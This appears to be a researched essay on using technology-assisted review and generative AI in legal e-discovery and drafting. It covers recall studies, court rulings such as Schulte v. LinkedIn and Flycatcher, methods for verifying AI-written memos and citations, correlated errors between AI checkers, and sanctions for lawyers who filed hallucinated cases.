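*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery*, a 2011 paper by Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack, did the most to change lawyers' minds about TAR. For years, the main objection had been that people would do better. Grossman and Cormack argued that TAR "can be more effective and more efficient" than having people read every document. They used results from a 2009 research competition in which teams searched 569,034 emails for documents on set topics. Across five topics, the teams using technology averaged about 77% recall and 85% precision, compared with about 59% and 32% for human reviewers.

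The comparison favoured the technology because Grossman and Cormack chose two teams they expected to do well, including one Cormack belonged to. William Webber re-examined the data later in 2011 and found that the human reviewers varied widely, with the best doing about as well as the technology-assisted teams. Grossman and Cormack's paper supports the claim that technology-assisted review *can* be better, but not that it usually is.

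The newest comparison tests a language model against a trained classifier working with human reviewers. *Results Are In* (Keeling) describes how the law firm Redgrave ran both on 45,004 documents from a public archive of opioid litigation. The language model tool, aiR, found 88% of the relevant documents. A team of 24 reviewers using Relativity's older active-learning tool found 64%, according to *Gen AI TAR* (Cameron). The 95% ranges are wide, at 78% to 94% for aiR and 52% to 75% for the team, because the estimates come from one expert's coding of 1,000 random documents, of which 73 were relevant.

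The language model also selected many more irrelevant documents. In the sample of 1,000, it selected about 224 documents, of which 64 were relevant (29% precision), while the team selected about 120, of which 47 were relevant (39% precision).

Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, re-analysed the data and argue that the headline comparison is unfair. The older process counted a document as relevant only if the software ranked it highly and a human reviewer then agreed, while aiR decided alone. Applying the same rule to both tools gives a different picture:

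| Who makes the final decision | Recall with active learning | Recall with aiR |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers, on documents the tool selected | 64% | 59.5% |
| The tool alone | 97.2% | 88% |

The 97.2% is unimpressive because it counts all 34,409 documents that the active-learning tool had put forward for review, about three-quarters of the collection. A more useful comparison is with another form of active learning, which Cormack and Grossman trained on 2,000 of the human reviewers' decisions. Its results were as good as aiR's, within the margin of error.

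Cormack and Grossman invented the methods that they say compare favourably with aiR, and Keeling's account appears on the website of the company that sells aiR. The study covers only one case and one set of instructions, which remain confidential. The opioid litigation was so widely reported that the results may not apply to an obscure dispute. The evidence suggests that a language model can do this work about as well as established methods, but not better.

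The re-analysis also shows how much reviewers disagree. The human team rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those that the team considered relevant. With the team making the final decisions, no tool could have achieved more than about 66% recall by the expert's standard.

It is not unusual for reviewers to disagree about which documents are relevant. Researchers measure agreement by dividing the number of documents that both reviewers call relevant by the number that at least one of them does. In earlier studies that Cormack and Grossman cite, this figure was between 16% and 35% for different professional reviewers. For one expert who coded the same documents twice, it was between 60% and 81%.

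A recall figure therefore depends on who coded the sample, and the 95% range does not account for that person's mistakes. If the person coding the 1,500 documents in the earlier example overlooked a third of the relevant ones, the true number of relevant documents among them would be 22 or 23 instead of 15, and recall would be about 88% instead of 92%. A second person should code at least part of the sample, and the two should discuss every document they disagree on.

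### From *Da Silva Moore* to *Schulte*

US courts accepted technology-assisted review (TAR) in three steps, all in opinions by Andrew Peck, then a federal magistrate judge in New York. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), he was the first judge to approve its use. *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (Peck, 2026) summarises the conditions for approval as a suitable case with many documents, a reasonable process, quality control, and costs in proportion to the dispute.

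In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015), Judge Andrew Peck wrote that it was "now black letter law" that courts would let a producing party use technology-assisted review (TAR). He also noted that decisions were split on how much that party had to reveal if the two sides disagreed. In *Hyles v. City of New York* (2016), he refused to make the city use TAR, because the party that produces the documents chooses the method.

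In the summer of 2026, a federal magistrate judge in northern California extended this approach to language models in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*. LinkedIn used 25 search strings to reduce its collection to 204,444 documents, then used aiR to classify them by relevance. People checked samples from each category. Peck and his co-author call it the first federal decision to accept generative AI in that role, although the plaintiffs never challenged its use.

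The plaintiffs objected to the search strings and asked for LinkedIn's elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking the output. Judge Laurel Beeler ruled against them on both points. On the search strings, the plaintiffs had not shown that any was too narrow, and running aiR on the complete files would have meant processing several terabytes. An earlier order in the case required a party to disclose that it was using TAR, and LinkedIn had done so. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes her as requiring the plaintiffs to identify a "specific deficiency" in what LinkedIn had produced before they could get the figures.

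ComplexDiscovery points out that only the producing party has the data needed to measure elusion, which puts the requesting party in a difficult position. The requesting party may find other signs of a gap, such as a reply whose original email is missing from the production. But a review can miss hundreds of documents without leaving such a clue.

Within days, other judges required more openness. In *FTC v. Uber*, a judge in the same district ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of 300 documents that its reviewers had coded as not relevant when they first trained the software. The FTC suspected that Uber was defining relevance too narrowly, and eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) reports that the judge saw no way to settle the question without data. If a tenth of those documents were relevant, the sample would contain about 30 of them, which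 should be enough to reveal that the definition was too narrow, though the sample would not measure the recall of the finished review. The judge also refused to raise Uber's recall target from 75% to 85%, but only because the production deadline was 11 days away.

In a Washington case about the administration of class-action settlements, Judge John Bates allowed technology-assisted review (TAR) only if the parties agreed on a protocol in advance. He also required the producing party to establish a validation process, because discovery would otherwise be "a black box", according to eDiscovery Today's *Court Agrees with Plaintiffs on Most Disputed Items* (2026).

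These rulings can be reconciled because Beeler applied an existing agreement that required little disclosure, while Bates was deciding what the rules should be at the start of a case. A party that wants its opponent's validation figures should therefore ask for them before the review begins. Berman and colleagues expect that courts may reach different conclusions when there is no agreement.

Two of the agreements from July 2026 show how much parties can obtain by negotiating. In *Zelis*, the requesting party receives the recall calculation and the relevant documents found in the final sample. In *Cerebras*, a party using a language model must disclose the model, its version, every instruction given to it and, within three business days, every change to those instructions. That party must also validate the excluded documents with a margin of error of two percentage points, which requires a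 sample of about 2,400 documents by the usual formula.

Few parties may want to go as far as *Cerebras*. Instructions to a model can reveal how lawyers see the case, and US law generally protects such material as attorney work product. Berman and colleagues advise lawyers to treat the instructions as protected, but note that it is not yet clear whether courts will agree.

The UK Competition Appeal Tribunal was more cautious in *Gormsen v. Meta* (December 2025), neither requiring nor prohibiting AI-assisted review. According to ComplexDiscovery's summary, it considered the technology generally acceptable as a supplement to human review, with rigorous checks, but questioned whether language-model tools were suitable for such a complex case.

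### Privileged documents

A party may be able to withhold a relevant document if it is privileged, such as a confidential email asking a lawyer for advice. Privilege needs a separate review because the errors and their consequences differ from those in a review for relevance.

Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) reports that technology-assisted review (TAR) has been less effective at finding privileged documents than relevant ones, and that many lawyers still have people check documents for privilege one by one. TAR has this difficulty partly because privilege often depends on facts outside the text. An email from a company's lawyer may contain legal advice or a comment on the budget, and copying in an outsider can destroy the protection. The software may lack information about which names belong to lawyers or which of them were acting as lawyers at the time.

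A recall that is acceptable for finding relevant documents may be far too low for finding privileged ones. If 600 of the 12,000 documents in the earlier example were privileged and the software identified 95% of them, the party would hand 30 privileged documents to its opponent. One might contain a lawyer's opinion that the party will lose. Lawyers can use software to decide which documents need the closest reading, but a low elusion rate is not a good enough reason to release the rest unread. They should also search the documents for every lawyer's name and email address.

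US federal courts can order the return of a privileged document, but an opponent who has read it will still know what it contains. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b), the party that disclosed the document keeps the privilege if the disclosure was accidental and the party took reasonable care to prevent it and acted promptly to correct it. A court can also make an order under Rule 502(d) that protects the party even if it was careless. The *Cerebras* parties agreed to protection under Rule 502(d), but Bates refused to impose such an order over the plaintiffs' objection. Without a Rule 502(d) order, a party may have to prove that its privilege review was reasonable, and records of its samples and corrections will help.

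### Can sampling validate a written analysis?

Labaton's *TAR and Feather Them* argues that lawyers should check generative AI the way they check technology-assisted review (TAR), by sampling the documents the AI did not select. This works when the model is sorting documents, because the collection is fixed, the model makes a decision about every document, and a person can code any of them again.

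Lawyers cannot necessarily validate a memo in the same way. Williams objects that these statistics do not fit a generated document, and I think that is right about omissions. Calculating recall requires a count of everything relevant, and nobody has a list of all the points a memo should have made.

But Williams's claim is too strong when the same tool performs the same task many times. Suppose it extracts the date of the last payment from 10,000 loan files. Those answers are a fixed set, so reviewers can estimate the error rate by checking 300 of them at random. If six are wrong, the estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 4.3%, so probably about 70 to 430 of the 10,000 dates are wrong. The reviewers have to find each date in the file themselves, because if they only followed the tool's citation, they would count the wrong date on page 2 of the debt file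 as correct.

When aiR classifies an email, it also writes a reason for its decision. A sample that validates the decisions does not validate the reasons, because the model may select the right email while misdescribing what its author agreed to. A lawyer who copies that description into a memo is relying on a statement that nobody has checked.

Sampling the claims in a single memo would help reviewers little. If they checked 60 of 200 claims and found no errors, the memo could still contain as many as eight wrong ones. Unlike 88,000 emails, 200 claims are few enough to check in full.

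## Checking a written analysis claim by claim

One wrong date in a brief, memo or summary can lose the case, so the reviewer has to test every material claim, meaning any claim that would change the conclusion or mislead the reader if it were false. Running the quickest tests first saves time. If a cited case does not exist, for example, the reviewer does not need to study the context of a quotation from it.

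### Six tests in order

The reviewer starts by splitting the text into claims. For example, "The creditor sued in time because the debtor last paid in March 2022" contains a date, an unstated rule and a conclusion, each of which can be wrong separately. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of AI-written Chinese legal research reports, pairs each citation with the passage around it, the claim it is supposed to support and the text of the source. A reviewer could sensibly use those four items as spreadsheet columns. The list of claims should also include those without a citation, which are easy to skip because they have no link to open.

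Next, the reviewer confirms that each source exists and that its name, reference, court and year match. Liu and colleagues describe an AI-written citation to *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* whose volume and page number lead to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* Someone who looked up only the numbers would find a real decision, but not the one named.

The third test is to compare every quotation with the original, word for word. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) reproduces an example from a court filing that cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* for the sentence "The duty to supervise is nondelegable." The case is real and the reference is correct, but the opinion does not contain that sentence.

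Then the reviewer reads enough of the source to judge whether it supports the claim. For a court decision, this means the cited page, the court's conclusion, and enough of the text between them to know whose view the page describes. Judges often summarise an argument before rejecting it, so a quotation can be accurate and still misrepresent the decision. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a set of test questions based on Korean judgments, includes a case in which the Supreme Court rejected the lower court's reasoning and sent the case back. One language model accepted a summary in which the Supreme Court agreed with the lower court.

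Not every citation needs such a close reading. In the two collections of US court documents that Verma used, about 70% of citations presented a case as direct support for a legal rule. The rest gave a case's appeal history or referred to background or contrary authority. A reviewer can usually check an appeal history in seconds.

The fifth test is whether the authority is still good law. A citator, a database of later decisions that cite a case, shows whether a court has overruled it. The reviewer has to check the specific rule as well as the case, because a decision can remain valid even when the standard it applied is no longer law.

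Finally, the reviewer compares each factual claim with the record. It helps to ask which document would prove the claim, and to open that document even if the AI cited another one.

In the debt file, the tool's answer passes several of these tests:

| Test | What the lawyer finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Split into claims | A filing date, a payment date, a four-year limit and the conclusion "in time" | Four claims to test |
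| Source exists | The complaint is in the file | Pass |
| Quotation | Page 2 contains the quoted words | Pass |
| Support | Page 2 contains only the creditor's allegation | Payment date unproven |
| Good law | The four-year limit still applies | Pass |
| Record | Page 31 shows the payment on 14 March 2021 | Payment date wrong |

The support test shows that the lawyer needs better evidence, and the comparison with the record reveals the error. The three tests that the answer passes are the easiest to automate. A tool could therefore correctly report that the source is real, the quotation is exact and the law is current, and the client would still lose a good defence.

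### Why reading the memo cannot reveal omissions

All six tests start from something in the text, so they can miss a point the text omits. Williams argues that reviewing the output cannot, "even in principle", meet a lawyer's duty to find omissions.

Imagine two versions of the debt file, one with the account statement on page 31 and one without it. A tool could write the same memo about both. The memo might be complete for the file without the statement, but it would be badly incomplete for the other. Because the wording is the same in both cases, a reader needs information from outside the memo to tell which file it describes.

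Reviewers have some outside information. An experienced litigator, for example, will expect a payment record even if the memo does not mention one. But reviewers have much less of this information in an unfamiliar area of law. Redoing the whole task would supply the missing information but use up the time the tool saved.

Asking another AI whether anything is missing does not seem to work well. *TriBench-Ko* tested 13 models on true-or-false questions about legal texts, including correct answers from which something legally necessary had been removed. Models received an F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1. The best overall model, GPT-5.4, scored 0.933 for detecting invented content but only 0.533 for omissions. The average for omissions across all models was 0.450, while tossing a coin would score about 0.5 if half the statements were true. The average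 fell to 0.293 when a list left out a relevant precedent.

Most of these models were small, and all had to answer briefly, so a current flagship model with time to reason might do better. But the errors are realistic. One model accepted a summary that correctly said a mortgage contract was void because a party lacked decision-making capacity. The summary left out the evidence for that finding and the court's reasons for rejecting the lower court's view. A reader without the court's judgment would have little reason to suspect that anything was missing.

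### Partial remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is for the lawyer to list the required points before reading the memo. For a time limit, the list would include the filing date, the last payment, the document that proves each, the length of the limit, and anything that could pause or restart it. Writing the list might take half an hour for a familiar type of case, and the lawyer can reuse it in similar cases. The lawyer has to write it first because someone who has just read the memo will tend to list what the memo contains. Even then, the list will not reveal a point the lawyer never thought of.

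Another remedy is an independent search that does not use the memo's citations or wording. Searching the debt file for every payment takes a few minutes, while repeating the legal research with other search terms or another database can take hours. Two searches also allow a rough estimate of how many cases both missed. Suppose the first finds 20 relevant cases and the second finds 15, of which 12 are the same. The first search found 12 of the second's 15, or 80%. If its 20 cases are also 80% of all the relevant cases, the total is about 25. Together the searches found 23, so both missed about two. The estimate assumes that the searches miss cases independently. If both rely on the same phrases, they will tend to miss the same cases, and the number missed will be higher than estimated.

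To search for contrary evidence, a reviewer first asks what would make the conclusion false. The creditor sued on 2 June 2025, so with a four-year limit, the answer "in time" is correct only if the debtor paid something on or after 2 June 2021. The lawyer can check the account statement for such a payment and reject the answer if there is none. This takes minutes when one fact decides the question. For a disputed point of law, the lawyer has to look for decisions that went the other way, and failing to find one in an hour does not prove that none exists.

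The most time-consuming remedy is a blind second reading, in which another person answers the same question from the file without seeing the AI's answer. It is also the most likely to reveal a point nobody had thought to look for. If a firm has 40 loan files that take three hours each, reading four of them this way adds 12 hours, and reading all 40 adds 120. The firm could choose the files with the most money at stake and a few at random, because only the random ones can be used to make an estimate for the rest.

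Williams lists what a lawyer can do when verification takes too much work: decline the task, do it without the tool, use the tool only for parts the lawyer can verify, redo all the work, or check what they can and accept the remaining risk. Using the tool for part of the work often makes the most sense. In the debt file, the tool could list every date with its page number, and the lawyer could decide which document proves the last payment.

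### The Princeton benchmark

Automatic citation checkers can do some of the testing. To measure how much, Liu and colleagues at Princeton built a benchmark of 1,300 excerpts. They took 1,000 from federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors in half of those excerpts. The other 300 are AI-written statements of what a case decided, and most of these statements are wrong.

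The five types of error are based on real court filings. The table shows the share of each type that two of the systems found.

| Type of error | How the test creates it | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | An invented volume, series or page number | 100% | 93.5% |
| Case name mismatch | One case's name with another's reference | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | The right case, but page 511 instead of 514 | 52.8% | 3.6% |
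| Misquotation | One or two words replaced by synonyms | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content | A real case cited for something it did not decide | 83.2% | 66.4% |

The main test compared five models, each working alone and as an agent that could search databases, open court opinions and search the web in up to 30 steps. GPT-5 did best, with recall (the share of errors it found) of 58.2% alone and 84.4% as an agent. Its F1 score as an agent was 55.0%.

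The F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision, the share of flagged passages that really contain an error, and R is recall. Solving for precision gives:

P = F1 × R ÷ (2R − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 ÷ (1.688 − 0.550) = 0.408

This figure matches the 40.8% that Liu and colleagues report for the same setting. About 59 of every 100 passages the agent flagged were false alarms.

The published percentages imply that the test excerpts contained 314 errors and that the agent found 265 of them. With a precision of 40.8%, it must have flagged roughly 650 passages, of which about 385 were false alarms that a reviewer would still have had to read. It also missed 49 errors: 25 wrong pages, 22 misrepresented cases and two misquotations. The misrepresented cases are the most worrying, because a case that does not support the argument can change the outcome. Reviewers therefore have reason to open the source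 when a passage is flagged, but can't safely skip it just because there is no flag.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, made the opposite trade-off when running the Opus 4.8 model. Its precision was 76.1%, so fewer than a quarter of its flags were false alarms, but it found only 62.8% of the errors. A law clerk with ten minutes to screen a brief might prefer it, while a signatory who will read the sources anyway would probably prefer a tool with higher recall.

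Real briefs may be harder to check than the benchmark. Its fake citations named series of law reports that do not exist, which makes them easier to spot than an invented case in a real series. The typical excerpt had only two citations, while the longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000. Even with short excerpts, the GPT-5 agent missed 18 errors because it ran out of steps. But it also found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs, such as citing volume 216 instead of 276, so it could also be useful for checking work done without AI.

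### Testing support alone

A checker that searches for its own sources can fail because it doesn't find the right page. Verma avoided this problem by giving 14 model configurations the text of the cited page, or the whole document if the citation had no page number, and asking whether it supported the statement. The models detected 93% to 100% of citations that led to an unrelated case. When only the page number was wrong, they detected 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

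When they missed a wrong page, it was usually because the page discussed the right topic. The same mistake could easily happen in the debt file, because page 2 does discuss the date of the last payment.

Giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason helped, but it still missed 40% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 18% in briefs. Explicitly telling models to look for support on the cited page also raised both their catch rates and their false alarms. In court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5% of the wrong pages and wrongly flagged 4.1% of valid citations, while GPT-4o caught 60.6% and wrongly flagged 34.9%. Some of the changed pages may still have supported the statement, since legal analysts who reviewed a small sample agreed with the intended answers in only 84% to 88% of cases.

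When errors are rare, a larger share of the flags are false alarms. Suppose a brief has 100 page citations and five are wrong. At the rates GPT-5.4 achieved on briefs when using extra reasoning, it would flag about four of the five, along with 14 of the 95 correct ones. The reviewer would open 18 sources instead of 100 to find four errors, but one error would remain among the 82 unflagged citations.

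### Access to legal databases

A checker also needs access to the law. Liu and colleagues gave their agents CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions with incomplete coverage. The test excerpts contained 132 correct citations that could not be found there. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them as errors, GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, and Claude Code flagged 10.9%. The better systems looked for other evidence, such as a later decision that cited the same case. A reviewer who cannot find a case in a free database should likewise record it as "not found" and keep looking.

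About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text, which helps explain why the agents found so few wrong pages. CourtListener also doesn't show whether a decision is still good law, so someone without a commercial subscription can't complete the fifth test there. Commercial databases can charge up to $100 per query, and the official federal system charges by the page.

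This affects people without a lawyer most, and newer AI models may be making it worse by citing more obscure cases, which are more likely to be missing from free databases. In the drafting test by Liu and colleagues, half of the cases in the GPT-3.5 documents had more than 500 later citations, while the median for one GPT-4o version was 105. The rate of invented citations in the same test fell and then rose again across ChatGPT generations.

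The first test, whether a case exists, is much easier in Canada because CanLII, a free national database, has nearly complete coverage of decisions since 2001. An Ontario tribunal has said that this check takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

### Asking a second AI

Having a second AI check the first is inexpensive, but it helps only if the two make different mistakes. If each is wrong on 8% of items and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 0.64% of items (0.08 × 0.08).

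In practice, their errors are often related. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. For two models that are each wrong 8% of the time, the share of items on which both are wrong is then:

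0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.048, or 4.8%

When the first model is wrong, the second will be wrong too about 60% of the time. Adding related models therefore helps less than adding independent ones. Hossain and colleagues estimate that n related judges are equivalent to n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation. By this formula, the three leading models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and ten judges built from five smaller models, with a correlation of 0.21, are equivalent to about 3.5.

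Combining strong and weak models makes their errors more independent, but the weak models can outvote the strong ones. A majority vote among the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a larger group that included small models. When models disagree, it is probably better to read the source than to rely on a majority vote.

Researchers disagree about how much strong models' errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that the errors of accurate models were more closely related, especially if the models came from the same developer. But *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on programming tasks. If overlap means the number of errors both models made divided by the number either made, the two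 models in the calculation above would overlap by about 42%. The difference may come from the tasks. Even 16% could be more than chance, since two independent models that were each wrong 10% of the time would overlap by about 5%.

Demir added a second AI to the multiple-choice test of court holdings. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone chose a wrong holding in 18.4% of items. Demir then accepted its answer only when pplx-decider, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, chose the same one. Requiring agreement reduced wrong citations to 9.4%, but the share of items sent to a person even though the right holding was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Per 100 items, the method prevents nine wrong citations and adds 9.7 unnecessary checks, so it is worthwhile if a wrong citation is even slightly worse than an unnecessary check.

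Still, the second model repeated about half of Gemini's wrong choices, although it was wrong on only 27% of all items. If their errors had been independent, at most about 5% of the citations would have remained wrong. Using a different type of model doesn't necessarily prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, another model that returns probabilities.

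The information given to the two models can matter more than how they differ. If a lawyer gives the second AI only page 2 and asks whether the page shows a payment on 14 March 2022, it will probably answer yes, because it does not have page 31. It would be much more likely to find the error if the lawyer gave it the whole file and asked the neutral question "When did the debtor last pay?"

The lawyer should then open the page that the second AI cites, because an AI's explanation is a poor substitute for the source. In the CSIRO experiment, people who relied on such explanations caught only about 40% of wrong answers. In *Flycatcher*, a case discussed in the next section, three rounds of AI review replaced any reading of the authorities.

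## Who answers for an error

In the United States, a lawyer who files a document answers for any errors that an AI tool put into it. But several people may have worked on that document. Doing a task, supervising it, vouching for the result and being liable for the harm are separate roles that can fall to different people.

In a case before the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026), the only fine for a brief with invented citations went to a supervisor who had neither done the research nor filed the brief. A new lawyer at a New York firm had used AI while helping to prepare it. The senior lawyer supervising her did not read the cases it cited, and asked local co-counsel in Pennsylvania to sign and file it. The judge's staff found the invented citations. Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports that there were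 at least eight. The senior lawyer then fired the new one. The judge ordered the senior lawyer to pay $4,000 to a legal aid nonprofit, and the local lawyer to share his firm's new AI policy with other Philadelphia lawyers as a lesson.

### Rule 11 and the professional rules

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires lawyers, and parties without lawyers, to sign every paper they file in a federal civil case. Whoever presents the paper certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will after further investigation.

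In *Business Guides v. Chromatic* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held that even a client who signs a paper has a "personal, nondelegable responsibility" for it. An honest belief is no defence if a reasonable person would have checked. LexPlug's *Garr v. U.S. Healthcare, Inc*, a summary of a 1994 appeals court decision, explains that a lawyer also can't rely solely on another lawyer's investigation. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the appeals court that covers New York said lawyers must at least read the authorities they cite.

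Under the current Rule 11, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a court must hold a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. The rule does not apply when the parties exchange evidence, but Richmond (2025) lists several other rules under which judges can sanction lawyers. One is Rule 26(g), which covers improperly certified responses to document requests and so applies to the large reviews described earlier.

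A judge who finds a violation of Rule 11 does not have to punish it. In the federal courts of New York, a judge who raises the problem without a motion from the other side can impose sanctions only after finding that the lawyer acted in bad faith. An opponent who wants sanctions must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing.

Lawyers also have professional duties outside the court rules. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which bind lawyers once a state adopts its own version. The most relevant ones are:

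- Rule 1.1 requires competence.
- Rule 3.3 forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement to a court or leave one uncorrected. It also requires lawyers to disclose controlling authority against their client if they know of it and the opponent has not cited it.
- Rules 5.1 and 5.3 require managers and supervisors to take reasonable steps to keep the work of other lawyers and non-lawyers within the rules. A supervisor answers for a colleague's violation after ordering or approving it, or after learning of it in time to limit the damage and doing nothing.
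- Rule 5.2 leaves junior lawyers responsible for their own conduct even when they follow orders, unless the supervisor has reasonably settled a debatable question. Whether a case exists is not a debatable question.

These rules deal better with false statements than with omissions. In the debt file, the creditor's lawyer signed a complaint with the wrong year for the last payment. If the case were in federal court, the debtor could invoke Rule 11, because the creditor's own account statement contradicts that date. The debtor's lawyer trusts the tool's answer and drops the time-limit defence, but has told the court nothing false and knows of nothing to correct. Only the duty of competence and a malpractice claim remain. To win that claim, the client would have to prove that the lawyer was careless and that the defence would have succeeded. The client could probably prove that the defence would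 have succeeded, because the creditor sued 80 days late. But the client first has to discover the mistake, and a small debt may not justify another lawsuit.

### How much checking the ABA expects

In July 2024, the ABA's ethics committee applied the Model Rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. It concluded that the right amount of verification depends on the tool and the task. A tool built for legal practice, or one that does a discrete task such as generating ideas, may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer's experience with it gives a reasonable basis for relying on it. Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* points out that the opinion does not bind lawyers, but state bars have borrowed from it. Mississippi's bar copied the passage about lighter checking word for word.

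The committee's main example is a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts. If the lawyer has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts and found them accurate, they do not necessarily have to read all the remaining contracts.

National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) argues that this standard is too lenient. Past experience is weak evidence because vendors keep changing their tools, as the ABA committee acknowledged. The committee also cited the study by Magesh and colleagues, which found that specialised legal tools often hallucinated. The Pennsylvania case supports the criticism. Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI’s Fake Cites* (2026) reports that the eight fake citations came from one of the "most premier" legal research tools.

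Elsewhere in the opinion, the committee tells lawyers to review AI output before submitting it to a court and to correct errors, including missing controlling authority. The criticism therefore goes too far in suggesting that a lawyer who follows the opinion could file unchecked citations. Letting the task determine the amount of checking is also sensible. A bad idea in a brainstorming list does little harm, because the lawyer will research it before using it. The standard is weaker where it allows lighter checking for specialised tools, because a product's intended market is weak evidence of its error rate.

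The contract example also lacks a sample size. Suppose a lawyer has 500 contracts, tests the tool on 20 at random and finds no errors. With 95% confidence, up to about 14% of the summaries, or nearly 70, could still be wrong. Testing 300 and finding no errors would make that upper limit much lower, but the lawyer would have read most of the contracts. National Law Review adds that the lawyer should consider how much harm a missed clause could do, and should run the test on the same documents and the same version of the tool as the real work. A merger agreement needs more checking than a one-page supply order.

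### From *Mata* to *Flycatcher*

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) was the first widely known sanctions decision over invented cases. Steven Schwartz did the research with ChatGPT, but he was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading the cases. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware later cited *Mata* for how the lawyers kept standing by the fake opinions after the judge questioned whether they existed.

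Judge Katherine Polk Failla went much further in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* in February 2026. Affable's lawyer, Steven Feldman, had filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, sent him a list of the errors and asked him to withdraw the brief. Feldman instead asked MacMull to check his new draft. MacMull reported the problem to the court, and Failla ordered Feldman to explain himself. In his response, Feldman attributed a quotation to *Mata* that came from an article about the case. His next brief cited another nonexistent case.

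Feldman said he had found cases through Google and put them through three rounds of AI review. He had told MacMull that he could not verify some citations because he had cancelled his research subscription, but he later admitted he had another way to access Westlaw and Lexis.

Failla needed to find only that Feldman knew his method would very probably produce false citations and avoided finding out whether it had, not that he knew the cases were fake. Before choosing a sanction, she considered whether he had acted in bad faith, harmed others, repeated the misconduct, or corrected his mistakes, and whether he was likely to do it again. She gave particular weight to the repetition and entered a default judgment against Affable, which lost the case without a trial on whether it had done anything wrong.

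Affable had not written the briefs, but Failla relied on *Link v. Wabash*, a 1962 Supreme Court decision which held that clients must accept the consequences of what their lawyers do. Rule 11 forbids judges from fining a represented client for its lawyer's bad legal arguments. A default judgment is not a fine, and Failla also used the court's inherent powers. Still, the damages could easily cost Affable more than a fine would have.

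The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that Affable's remedy is presumably to sue Feldman for malpractice. A malpractice claim is worth only what Feldman or an insurer can pay. In October 2026, Failla ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 for MacMull's fees and costs. MacMull had asked for $43,086.59, but Failla cut the fees by 10%, largely because Feldman worked alone and had limited means (National Law Review, 2026).

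### Violations without a sanction

Many lawyers who cite invented cases receive no penalty. In *Mercante v. Tarzia* (October 2026), a defence lawyer in Brooklyn cited a nonexistent case and admitted he had used AI to find cases without checking them. Judge Margo Brodie found that he had violated Rule 11 but imposed no sanction. As Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse* (2026) explains, a magistrate judge had decided a warning was enough, and Brodie could overturn that decision only if it was clearly wrong or contrary to law. Brodie added that the magistrate judge could well have imposed sanctions.

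Correcting an error quickly can help a lawyer avoid sanctions. Mealey's *Sanctions Imposed For Canceled Deposition But Not For Fake Case Citation* (2026) describes a California lawyer who promptly replaced a brief that allegedly contained an invented case and told the court how her firm would prevent a repeat. The magistrate judge refused to sanction her for the brief, but sanctioned her and her client for cancelling a deposition at the last minute.

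The contrast with *Flycatcher* suggests that judges punish a lawyer's conduct after an error at least as much as the error itself. This gives lawyers a good reason to admit mistakes, but it also makes the size of a penalty a poor measure of the damage the error could have done.

### Local counsel and borrowed signatures

Many US courts require an out-of-state lawyer to work with a local one, who may see a brief only shortly before the deadline. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports on such a case in Delaware, where a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had violated the rules of professional conduct but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

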